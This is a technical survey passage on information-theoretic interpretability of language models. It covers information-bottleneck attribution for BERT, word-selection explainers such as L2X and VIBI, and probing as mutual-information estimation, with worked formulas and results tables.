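Jiang and colleagues add noise to the representations of all the words at once and look for the most noise they can add while BERT still gives the right answer. If they can add only a little noise to a word, the prediction needs that word. Li and colleagues' tool instead adds noise to one word's representation and measures how much the prediction changes.

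The method is based on the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999 as a way to decide what a compressed description should keep. The method maximises $I(Y;Z)-\beta\,I(R;Z)$, where $Z$ is the noisy copy of a representation $R$, $Y$ is the output and $\beta$ is the penalty per bit of $I(R;Z)$. Suppose that keeping one word clear adds 100 bits to $I(R;Z)$ and 0.5 bits to $I(Y;Z)$. If $\beta$ is 0.001, the penalty is 0.1 and the word is worth keeping, but if $\beta$ is 0.01, the penalty is 1, which is more than the 0.5 bits gained.

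### The bottleneck in image models

Schulz and colleagues inserted a bottleneck into two trained image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, without changing the classifiers' parameters. Earlier researchers had mostly trained networks with the bottleneck already inside them. The bottleneck replaces part of each feature (each number in a layer's output) with noise. They fit the amount of noise to each image separately, in ten optimisation steps on ten copies of the image, so one heatmap takes 100 runs of the network. They also trained a second network to predict the noise levels for any new image in a single pass, but it did worse in their tests, so they recommend fitting the noise to each image.

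The slower version uses the target class to choose the noise, which affects how to interpret the heatmap. Without added noise, ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of the images correctly. With noise fitted to each image at the best-performing $\beta$, it classified 98.4% correctly, because the noise had removed evidence for the wrong classes. The second network chooses the noise without access to the target class, and with its noise at the same $\beta$, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 66.0%.

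So the scores show which evidence is enough for the target class, and leave out evidence against it. In the review "The acting is good, but the film is a bore", *good* should score close to zero if the target class is "unfavourable", even if it made the model less confident in that class. Li and colleagues' tool is meant to show *good* as having the opposite polarity.

To test the heatmaps, Schulz and colleagues took 11,849 photographs in which the labelled object fills less than a third of the picture. For a box of n pixels drawn around the object, they took the n highest-scoring pixels and measured the share that fell inside the box. This share was 62.0% for ResNet-50 and 59.3% for VGG-16, compared with 46.8% and 44.1% for the best of the rival methods. The test assumes that the network relies on pixels of the object itself and not on its surroundings, such as the tracks under a locomotive.

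### What a mask costs in bits

Jiang and colleagues insert the same bottleneck after one of BERT's twelve layers. If feature $i$ has the value $R_i$, and its mean and standard deviation at that layer are $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$, the next layer receives

$$Z_i=m_iR_i+(1-m_i)\,\varepsilon_i,\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(\mu_i,\sigma_i^2).$$

The method learns a mask $m_i$, a number between 0 and 1, for every feature of every token. A mask of 1 leaves the feature unchanged, while a mask of 0 replaces it with noise that has the same mean and variance, so that the later layers still receive values in their usual range. The masks start at about 0.993, which adds almost no noise, and the method then adjusts them in ten steps for each text separately.

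To count the bits that survive, we compare what $Z_i$ looks like for this particular text with what it looks like in general. For this text it is normally distributed, with mean $m_iR_i+(1-m_i)\mu_i$ and standard deviation $(1-m_i)\sigma_i$. For the unknown general distribution, Jiang and colleagues use the same substitute as the image method, a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The KL divergence between two normal distributions has an exact formula. Writing $r_i$ for the number of standard deviations between the feature and its mean, it is

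$$\mathrm{KL}_i=-\log_2(1-m_i)+\frac{(1-m_i)^2+m_i^2r_i^2-1}{2\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

Take a feature one standard deviation from its mean, so that $r_i=1$. With a mask of 0.5, the first term is 1 bit and the second is −0.36, which leaves 0.64 bits. The costs at other masks are:

| Mask | Bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 3.19 |
| 0.993 (the starting value) | about 7.2 |

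The information penalty grows without limit as the mask approaches 1, because a real number without noise could carry infinitely many bits. Near 0, opening the mask slightly adds almost nothing to the penalty, so there is little pressure to close it completely for a useful feature. Real masks therefore only approach the ideal case covered by the guarantee that Schulz and colleagues give for regions scoring zero.

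The information penalty also depends on how far the feature's value is from its mean. With a mask of 0.5, the penalty is 0.46 bits for a feature at its mean and 1.18 bits for one two standard deviations away. A token with unusual features can therefore score higher than a token with ordinary ones, even if their masks are identical.

A token's attribution score is the sum over its 768 features. If ten features, each one standard deviation from the mean, have masks of 0.9 and the rest have masks of 0, the token scores about 32 bits. Because the method treats features as independent, it double-counts information that two features share.

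### Why the total is an upper bound

Using the substitute $q(z)$ in place of the unknown $p(z)$ can only raise the estimate. The proof multiplies and divides by $q(z)$ inside the logarithm of the mutual information, which splits it into two averages:

$$I(R;Z)=\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{p(z\mid r)}{q(z)}\right]+\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right].$$

The first is the average KL divergence that the method computes. The second, which the method leaves out, equals $-\mathrm{KL}(p(z)\,\|\,q(z))$ and is never positive.

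Jiang and colleagues write the omitted term as $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, with the distributions in the wrong order. The bound still holds because KL divergence is never negative in either order. Schulz and colleagues thank a reader for finding a mistake in the corresponding equation of their own paper, so the error may come from an early version of that paper.

The bound applies to the average over many texts. For a single text, the omitted term can have either sign, so the noisy representation of a token with a score of 32 bits may carry more than 32 bits.

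The other half of the objective, $I(Y;Z)$, needs no new machinery. BERT's remaining layers predict the answer from the noisy representation, and their cross-entropy gives a lower bound on $I(Y;Z)$, just as the probe's did for *love*. The method therefore minimises

$$\mathcal L=\text{cross-entropy}+\beta\sum_i\mathrm{KL}_i.$$

Jiang and colleagues chose $\beta$ so that the weighted information penalty is about ten times as large as the classification loss. This gave $\beta = 10^{-5}$ for most of their datasets. Such a small value makes sense because the penalty sums over hundreds of features for every token.

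### The degradation test

To find out whether the highest-scoring words really matter, Jiang and colleagues used a degradation test, which has five steps:

1. Score every token in a text, given the model and the target class.
2. Sort the tokens from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Delete the top $k$ tokens.
4. Run the original model, without the bottleneck, on what is left, and record the probability it gives to the target class.
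5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, deleting more each time, until no tokens remain.

They average the probability over all the texts at each step. To draw curves for different datasets on one scale, they convert the average $\bar p$ into

$$d=\frac{\bar p-p_{\min}}{p_0-p_{\min}},$$

where $p_0$ is the original probability and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest that any method reaches once all the tokens are gone. If the probability starts at 0.95 and can fall to 0.45, a value of 0.70 gives $d=0.5$. They call this the normalised probability drop, although it starts at 1 and falls towards 0. A steep early fall means that the method found important words.

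Jiang et al. compared the bottleneck with random scores and two common attribution methods, LIME and Integrated Gradients. LIME deletes random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. The datasets were IMDB (film reviews), AG News (news articles sorted by topic), and two collections of sentence pairs, MNLI and RTE, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. MNLI has a "matched" test set with the same genres as the training data and a "mismatched" one with new genres.

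This is how far the probability of the target class fell after they deleted the top 11% of tokens:

| Dataset | Information bottleneck | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| MNLI matched | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 | 0.106 |
| MNLI mismatched | 0.367 | 0.233 | 0.260 | 0.106 |
| AG News | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| RTE | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

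Jiang and colleagues claim that their bottleneck beats both LIME and Integrated Gradients on four datasets, counting MNLI once, but at this level of deletion it does so on only three. On AG News it scores 0.029, below both. No method scores above 0.04 there, so the test hardly separates them, perhaps because a news article contains many words that indicate its topic. On RTE, the bottleneck leads Integrated Gradients by only 0.016, on 277 examples and with no error margins. Its leads on IMDB and MNLI are much larger, and those test sets contain thousands of texts.

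However, the competing methods ran with modest settings. LIME used 100 altered copies of each text, the most that fitted in the graphics card's memory. IMDB reviews average 231 words (Chen et al., 2018, *Learning to Explain*), so 100 copies are not many for estimating how much each word matters. Integrated Gradients used ten steps along its path and took 2 hours for 25,000 texts, compared with 10 hours for the bottleneck and 13 for LIME. If its running time is proportional to the number of steps, it could have used about 50 steps in the time the bottleneck took.

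On images, Schulz and colleagues had deleted the highest-scoring parts first in one test. In another, they deleted the lowest-scoring parts first, to see whether the network could still classify the picture from the rest. They reported the area between the two curves. Jiang and colleagues deleted only the highest-scoring words. Their results therefore show that removing those words harms the prediction, but not that the words are enough for the prediction, which is what the bottleneck optimises for.

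### Sensitivity to the layer and to $\beta$

For the main results, Jiang and colleagues placed the bottleneck after layer 9, except on RTE, where they placed it after layer 10 and set $\beta$ to $10^{-4}$. They also tried every layer on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Layers 1, 8 and 9 scored best, and among the rest, earlier layers generally did better than later ones.

Jiang et al. suggest that layer 1 works because the tokens are still distinct there, so the masks can pick out the sentiment of single words. For layers 8 and 9, they cite experiments in which BERT stopped at one of those layers and did almost as well as the full model, and they conclude that these layers encode abundant information for the prediction. But by the data-processing inequality, layer 9 as a whole cannot contain more information about the answer than layer 1. BERT may have rearranged that information by layer 9, gathering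 the evidence at fewer positions.

This arrangement also makes the scores harder to interpret. Schulz and colleagues placed their bottleneck in a layer where each feature still belonged to one area of the image. After nine layers of BERT, every position contains information from the others. If the meaning of *bore* has already reached the classification token, the bottleneck can completely hide the vector at the position of *bore* without affecting the prediction. A low score then means that the prediction doesn't depend on that vector after layer 9, though it may still depend on the word.

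In the examples Jiang and colleagues show, the positions and the words seem to match. In a favourable review, *liked* and *intrigued* have the highest scores at most layers. In a pair of contradictory sentences, *never* stands out from layer 7 onwards.

If $\beta$ is too large, the noise destroys the evidence. On ResNet-50, increasing $\beta$ tenfold from the best-performing value cut accuracy from 98.4% to 42.7%. If $\beta$ is too small, almost everything gets through. At $10^{-6}$ or below, Jiang and colleagues got about the same degradation curve as when they used the representation itself as the attribution map. This is probably because, under the formula for the information penalty, masks that all stay close to their common starting value leave tokens differing only in how far their features lie from their means.

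Users therefore have to choose a layer and a $\beta$, and the degradation test is an obvious way to choose them. Schulz and colleagues searched for the settings with the best degradation score, but ran rival methods with their inventors' suggested settings. Jiang and colleagues do not explain why they chose layer 9, but their layer comparison used reviews from the test data. If that comparison guided the choice, it gave the bottleneck an advantage that LIME and Integrated Gradients did not get.

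### Selecting words instead of adding noise

Other researchers apply the same theory to the input text, and either keep or remove each word. The explanation is a short list of words, which is easier to read than several hundred noise levels per token but gives no information about the layers.

Chen and colleagues call their method L2X, for "learning to explain". It trains one network, the explainer, to choose the $k$ words $X_S$ that carry the most information about the model's output $Y$. A second network tries to predict that output from the chosen words alone, with all the others set to zero. Its predictions $q$ give a lower bound,

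$$I(X_S;Y)\ge H(Y)+\mathbb E\left[\log_2 q(Y\mid X_S)\right],$$

and the two networks train together to raise it. Choosing a word is all-or-nothing, which leaves no gradient to follow, so during training they use a smooth approximation in which every word has a weight between 0 and 1. After training, an explanation takes one pass through the explainer, whereas the noise method has to optimise its masks afresh for every text.

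They tested L2X on a convolutional network that classified IMDB reviews with 90% accuracy. When they gave the network only the ten words L2X chose, its classification matched the one for the full review 90.8% of the time. People who saw the ten words agreed with the network's classification 84.4% of the time, excluding reviews they judged neutral.

The first of those tests matters because the explainer and the second network could develop a code. The explainer might pick *the* whenever the model's output is favourable and *a* whenever it is not, and the second network could learn to predict the output from this pattern. The chosen words would then carry a great deal of information about the output without explaining it. The original model has not learned the code, so it would fail on such words. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) adds, more generally, that L2X maximises mutual information only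 if the second network's predictions match the true distribution of the output given the chosen words.

In *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021) complete the bottleneck objective with a penalty on information about the input. L2X is the special case of their method, VIBI, in which the penalty's weight $\beta$ is zero. They argue that the penalty discourages repetition. If *great* occurs many times in a review, for example, VIBI should select "great, thought-provoking" over "great, great".

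It's hard to see how the penalty could do this. VIBI computes the KL divergence between the explainer's selection probabilities and a fixed distribution, so replacing *thought-provoking* with a second *great* does not change the penalty if the explainer selects both with the same probability. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) reports tuning results on IMDB that are consistent with this doubt. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.3, with the other setting unchanged, moved VIBI's brevity score only from 3.81 to 3.82.

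Bang and colleagues explained an LSTM trained on IMDB, and measured how often their second network matched its verdict from the selected text alone:

| Selected text | L2X | VIBI |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 72.7% | 73.1% |
| Five words | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| One run of five words | 60.1% | 63.2% |
| Three runs of five words | 69.4% | 66.0% |

VIBI is ahead in three of the four cases, though its lead in the first is smaller than the 0.8-point margin of error. The figures are the best of three runs. VIBI's advantage was clearer with human readers, who had to infer the LSTM's prediction from five words and could also answer "neutral". They matched the prediction 44.7% of the time with VIBI's words, 35.6% with L2X's and 33.8% with LIME's. These results are not comparable with the 84.4% reported in L2X's own paper, which used ten words and a different model, and left neutral answers out of the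 count.

L2X and VIBI explain a model that already exists. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, build a new one. One BERT network selects sentences, called the rationale, and another predicts the answer from those sentences only. Their loss is

$$\text{cross-entropy}+\beta\sum_j\mathrm{KL}\big(p_j\,\|\,\pi\big),$$

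where $p_j$ is the probability of selecting sentence $j$ and $\pi$ is the share of sentences that the rationale should contain. If $\pi$ is 0.2, selecting a sentence with certainty costs $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, and leaving it out with certainty costs 0.32 bits. The network therefore needs a good reason to include a sentence.

The team acknowledges that this penalty does not necessarily limit information about the text. A mask that always keeps every sentence is independent of the text, yet lets all the text through. They avoid this by keeping $\pi$ below 0.5. In effect, the penalty controls the length of the selection, and it does so well. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, they aimed to keep 20% of the sentences and kept 22%. A simpler penalty on the number of selected sentences, designed to stop at the same target, kept 4%.

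They tested the model on five classification tasks from ERASER, a benchmark with human-marked rationales. It scored between 0.4 and 7 points below a BERT model given the full text, and higher than the simpler penalty on all five tasks. It also matched the human rationales more closely than the simpler penalty did, though on fact-checking the difference was only 45.5 versus 44.9. When human rationales were provided for a quarter of the training examples, its fact-checking score rose from 84.7 to 88.8, close to the full-text model's 89.5.

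Paranjape and colleagues criticise VIBI for not guaranteeing a rationale shorter than the input. The criticism holds during training, when unselected words keep small weights, but the published version always returns exactly $k$ pieces of text.

Their own design guarantees that the second network used only the rationale, but it doesn't show how the network interpreted those sentences. In one error, the model accepted the claim that "unforced labor" is a reason for human trafficking, apparently because the source document mentioned forced labour.

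### Decoder models

BERT reads a whole text and, after fine-tuning, gives it one label. Decoder models such as Llama and Qwen generate text one token at a time, predicting each token from the ones before it. *Noiser* (2025), which introduces an attribution method based on small changes to the input, defines the task for these models as scoring all the preceding tokens again for each token the model generates. A noise bottleneck fitted in the usual way would need new masks for each generated token. At 100 runs per set of masks, explaining a 500-token answer would take 50,000 runs.

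*An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) puts a noise bottleneck into Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 to make memorised training text harder to recover. The bottleneck sits between the last layer and the step that predicts the next token, and training changes only the bottleneck's parameters. This position would not suit attribution, because the latest token's vector already contains everything the model will use, so noise there cannot show which earlier words mattered.

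Some attribution methods for decoders use parts of the same approach. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik and Bastian (2026) mask tokens and use KL divergence to measure the information lost. They combine this with second-order derivatives and a measure of how tokens influence each other across layers, and report more faithful attributions than existing methods. Such comparisons can be misleading, because an explanation can score better on a removal test merely by retaining more of the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) tries to correct this problem.

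Like the BERT method, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns masks, but in its experiments on whole components it masks attention heads and feed-forward blocks instead of words. On addition problems, it scored 1.89 on a measure of how well the selected components preserve the model's performance, compared with 1.20 for Integrated Gradients.

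## Probing as estimating mutual information (Pimentel et al., 2020)

Probing tests whether a representation contains a linguistic property, whether or not the model's prediction depends on it. Before 2020, researchers usually judged probes by their accuracy and preferred simple ones, often linear. They reasoned that a simple probe could find structure in a representation but could not learn the task by itself. Pimentel and colleagues proposed that a probe should estimate the mutual information between the representation and the property. If that is the goal, they argue, researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex it is.

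### Why the best-performing probe gives the best estimate

Let $T$ be a word's tag and $R$ its representation. A probe's cross-entropy, $H_q(T\mid R)$, exceeds the true conditional entropy by the average KL divergence between the true distribution $p$ and the probe's version $q$, which is never negative. Therefore

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)+\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\;\ge\;H(T)-H_q(T\mid R).$$

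$H(T)$ is the same for every probe, so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the highest lower bound on the mutual information, and therefore the closest estimate. Suppose a simple probe for *love* has a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits and a larger one has 0.5. Their lower bounds are 0.4 and 0.5 bits, and the true value is 0.531, so choosing the simple probe would make the estimate worse.

The argument applies to cross-entropy on new text. A large probe that merely memorised its training examples would do badly there, so the rule does not favour it.

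Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe's high accuracy shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure, or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn to predict tags from a representation only if the representation contains information about the tags.

### Control functions and gain

A probe still needs a baseline. BERT's representations carry at least 3.38 of the 3.61 bits of information in English part-of-speech labels, but most words are unambiguous, so much of this information may come from the word's identity alone. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks change the labels that a probe has to predict. Pimentel and colleagues instead use a control function $c$ to remove some information from the representation, and the probe predicts the labels from what remains.

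Their control functions remove the context in two steps. First, a function called id maps the representation of a word in a sentence to the word itself, $W$. Then a look-up function $e$ replaces the word with a fixed vector that is the same in every sentence. By the data-processing inequality,

$$I(T;R)\;\ge\;I(T;\mathrm{id}(R))=I(T;W)\;\ge\;I(T;e(W)).$$

The gain is the information that the control function removes:

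$$\mathcal G(T,R,c)=I(T;R)-I(T;c(R))=H(T\mid c(R))-H(T\mid R).$$

A toy language has two words, each making up half of all text. *The* is always a determiner, while *love* is a noun half the time and a verb the other half. The entropy of the tag is 1.5 bits, and knowing the word removes 1 bit of it. If the representation identifies the word and also, as in the earlier example, justifies 90% confidence in one tag for *love*, it removes 1.27 bits in total, so the gain from context is 0.27 bits.

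The gain equals a conditional mutual information, the information that $R$ carries about $T$ for someone who already knows $c(R)$. To see why, split the information in the pair $(R, c(R))$:

$$I(T;R,c(R))=I(T;c(R))+I(T;R\mid c(R)).$$

Since $c(R)$ is computed from $R$, adding it to $R$ tells us nothing new, and the left-hand side is just $I(T;R)$. Rearranging gives

$$I(T;R\mid c(R))=I(T;R)-I(T;c(R))=\mathcal G(T,R,c).$$

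So the true gain is never negative, and it measures how much information the representation carries about a word's tag beyond what the word itself provides.

### Theorem 1: BERT knows what the sentence knows

The id function exists only if a representation always determines its word. Pimentel and colleagues guarantee this with a stronger assumption, that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences or for two positions in one sentence. Someone with unlimited computing power could then reconstruct any sentence from BERT's output, so BERT has an inverse. Writing $S$ for the sentence, Theorem 1 follows from applying the data-processing inequality twice:

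$$I(T;S)\;\ge\;I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))\;\ge\;I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S)))=I(T;S).$$

The first inequality holds because BERT's output is a function of the sentence, and the second because the reconstructed sentence is a function of BERT's output. The first and last terms are the same, so the middle term must equal them. BERT's representations therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

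The same reasoning works for a single word. Under the assumption, the vector for *love* in "love is blind" identifies the whole sentence as well as the word's position. The true gain over a control that keeps only the word is therefore

$$I(T;S)-I(T;W)=I(T;S\mid W).$$

This formula measures how much the rest of a sentence reveals about a word's tag. That amount depends on the language, such as English or Turkish, and not on BERT, which does not appear in the formula. Pimentel and colleagues therefore conclude that a perfect probe would give us information about the language, not the model. In the two-word language, if the assumption holds, the remaining 10% of the uncertainty about the tag of *love* comes from sentences that leave the tag ambiguous, so a better network could not remove that uncertainty.

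A perfect probe would also find the same amount of information in a network with random parameters, as long as that network gave different sentences different representations, so training BERT must have done something other than add information. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that it made the information easier to extract. They call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but don't offer one. The number of layers in the probe is not an adequate measure, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough. Other researchers had already proposed codelength and usable information. Pimentel and colleagues cite both, and note that usable information may be an exception to their remark that nobody had tried to define ease of extraction. Researchers later proposed a version of mutual information for observers with limited data.

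Pimentel et al.'s advice to use the best probe is right for estimating mutual information, but the closer a probe is to perfect, the less its result depends on the language model.

The same problem arises in research on causal abstraction, which tries to show that a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers swap parts of the network's internal state and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a similar uniqueness assumption, along with several others, to prove that any algorithm can be matched to any network that solves the task if the map between them can be arbitrarily complex. In experiments, they took language models with random parameters, which could not work out which of two people receives something, and matched them to an algorithm for that task. They write that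 probing researchers never resolved their own debate about complexity.

### Does every sentence have its own representation?

Pimentel and colleagues call their assumption that each sentence has a unique embedding mild. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many real vectors, and if every embedding were drawn at random from a normal distribution, the chance of drawing the same one twice would be zero. But BERT does not draw its vectors at random. A network could map every sentence to the same vector, so having more vectors than sentences makes unique embeddings possible but does not guarantee them.

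In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove injectivity for decoder models, which read text from left to right. (A function is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output.) For two different prompts, they treat the squared distance between the model's final representations of the last tokens as a function of the model's parameters. The model's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this function is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so small that randomly chosen parameters have no chance of falling in it.

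One choice of parameters that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first case. For example, if the prompts first differ before the last token, an attention head can make the last token's vector depend almost entirely on the position where they first differ. Random initial parameters therefore separate the prompts with probability one. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1 cannot move a region of positive volume in parameter space into the thin set, so the prompts stay separate after any finite number of training steps.

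They also looked for collisions directly. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, no two had the same last-token representation in any layer of the models they tested. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 in the last, both above their collision threshold of 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest representations, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions in over 343 billion pairs per model.

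Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from its hidden states by working from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average for 20 tokens. However, SIPIT needs the states at every position, and it can run the model to check each guess, whereas a probe has to learn the inverse from examples.

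The proof doesn't cover BERT, in which every word's representation depends on the words on both sides. A similar proof seems plausible, because BERT is built from similar smooth components. For decoders, the assumption is false as Pimentel and colleagues state it. A decoder gives *love* the same vector in "love is blind" and "love is kind", because a word's vector doesn't depend on later words. The full sequence of vectors can still identify the sentence, so Theorem 1 still holds. But a single vector may not identify the sentence, so even a perfect probe that sees only the decoder's vector for *love* may have less information about the word's tag than the sentence contains.

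The proof also treats numbers as infinitely precise. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, notes that such a guarantee does not cover hard gradient clipping or low-precision training, both of which are common in training large models. In experiments with LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, he found no collisions at full precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits, but a small number after rounding to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with 4-bit weights, but this is a weaker test because rounding the weights changes the function the model computes without directly merging nearby vectors.

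Some collisions are unavoidable for long prompts. A representation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits if each number has 16. Specifying a token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so one vector can distinguish arbitrary prompts of up to about 3,900 tokens. The model accepts prompts more than thirty times as long, so some of these must share a vector. Most such prompts would be gibberish, and *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) accordingly treats language models as invertible only for the inputs they actually receive.

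BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so it does not face this limit. For the short sentences in a linguistic corpus, the assumption is probably true. But mutual information does not depend on how far apart two vectors are. A difference of 0.001 counts as much as a difference of 10, although a probe trained on a few thousand examples may be unable to use the smaller one.

### Multilingual BERT in eleven languages

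Pimentel and colleagues tested their method on multilingual BERT, a single model trained on text in many languages. They used the Universal Dependencies project's annotated corpora in Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Turkish and Urdu. BERT splits some words into pieces, so they averaged the pieces' vectors to get one representation per word.

In one task, the probe predicted a word's part of speech. In the second, it predicted the word's dependency label, which names the word's relation to its grammatical parent. For example, *love* is the subject in "love is blind" but the object in "greed can blind love". For the second task, the probe received the representations of both the word and its parent.

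They compared BERT with two controls that ignore context, fastText and one-hot. FastText supplies a pre-trained vector for each word, built partly from the word's letter sequences. One-hot, as they call it, gives each word an arbitrary vector that is adjusted only while the probe trains. For every estimate, they trained 50 neural probes with randomly chosen depths, widths and dropout rates, picked the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and measured its cross-entropy on a test set.

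The first four columns of numbers below are for part of speech, and the last is for dependency labels. All are in bits, and the gains are relative to fastText.

| Language | Entropy of tags | Left given BERT | Left given fastText | Gain, part of speech | Gain, dependency label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
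| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

On part of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that words are not very ambiguous in this respect, and that part of speech is a poor test of what contextual representations add. On dependency labels, BERT did better in every language, with the largest gain in English (0.55 bits, or 12.2% of the entropy of the labels).

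Pimentel et al. describe BERT as containing at most 12% more information than the control, but that percentage is a share of the total entropy. For English dependency labels, fastText provided 3.48 bits and BERT provided 4.03, about 16% more. The gain also looks larger relative to the uncertainty that remained with fastText. BERT reduced it from 1.00 bits to 0.45, and accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The measurements support the claim that a word's identity accounts for most of the information, but whether BERT's contribution is small depends on the denominator.

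Sampling error matters too. The Marathi part-of-speech figures come from a test set of only 412 words, and the paper reports no error margins.

### How an estimated gain can be negative

Six of the estimated gains for part of speech are below zero, though the true gain cannot be. Each estimate is the difference between two cross-entropies, and each cross-entropy includes its own probe's error:

$$\hat{\mathcal G}=\mathcal G-\mathrm{KL}_{R}+\mathrm{KL}_{c(R)}.$$

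Here $\mathrm{KL}_R$ is the average KL divergence for the probe on BERT, and $\mathrm{KL}_{c(R)}$ is the average for the probe on the control. In the two-word language, the true gain was 0.27 bits. If $\mathrm{KL}_R$ is 0.30 bits and $\mathrm{KL}_{c(R)}$ is 0.02 bits, the estimated gain is about −0.01 bits.

The Turkish estimate of −0.13 therefore means that, apart from sampling error, the probe on BERT fell short of a perfect probe by at least 0.13 bits more than the probe on fastText did. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the relevant functions from limited data. In theory, a probe on BERT can always do at least as well as one on fastText by recovering the word and then looking up its fastText vector, but it would have to learn both steps from the training set.

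Even recovering the word is not trivial. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a linear map to reconstruct the input vectors of English BERT from its last-layer vectors. They counted a token as recovered if its own input vector was closer to the map's output than any other input vector in the same sentence. The map recovered 93% of tokens, but it only had to distinguish each one from a few dozen others, not from the entire vocabulary.

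Estimation errors can inflate a gain as well as hide it. If each word has its own vector, fastText and one-hot vectors both identify the word, so they carry the same mutual information with the tag, and BERT's true gain over either should be the same. But the estimated gain in Tamil is −0.11 bits over fastText and 0.99 over one-hot vectors, and in English it is 0.16 and 0.41. The differences must come from the probes. A probe on one-hot vectors has no basis for predicting the tag of a word absent from its training data, whereas fastText builds its vectors from letter sequences, so a probe on them can use familiar word endings.

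A single probe gives a lower bound on mutual information, because its error can only lower the estimate. The difference between two such bounds, however, may be too high or too low, so the positive gains do not establish how much information BERT adds. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no remedy for this.

### The dispute over control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues agree with Hewitt and Liang that probes need controls, but they object to control tasks for several reasons. A control task gives each word a single random tag, so *love* is always a noun or always a verb. This removes the ambiguity that makes the real task depend on context, and the resulting task doesn't resemble natural language.

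The best solution to such a task is a look-up table that returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. If 5% of the words in the test set are new and the guess is wrong 90% of the time, the table scores 95.5% without learning any parameters. Choosing a probe for its selectivity therefore means choosing one that is bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues ask why memorising should count against a probe, since people also have to memorise words to learn a language.

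Hewitt and Liang had found a difference between ELMo's representations of words in and out of context with a linear probe but not with a larger one, and took this as a reason to value selectivity. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe was still not good enough, and that the linear probe's result shows only that the information is more accessible in context. This concedes a lot, because many users of simple probes wanted to measure accessibility.

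Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original dichotomy by rearranging the same equation:

$$H_q(T\mid R)=H(T)-I(T;R)+\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

A low cross-entropy can come from a representation with a lot of information about the tag, or from a probe that has learned to extract that information well. For *love*, the cross-entropy is 0.6 bits if the representation carries 0.531 bits and the probe has an error of 0.131 bits, but also if the representation carries 0.4 bits and the probe is perfect.

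Each side is right about a different claim. No probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy than the information in the representation allows, so a low cross-entropy always shows that the information is there. Estimated gains are harder to interpret because a difference between two cross-entropies may come from the representations or from the probes.

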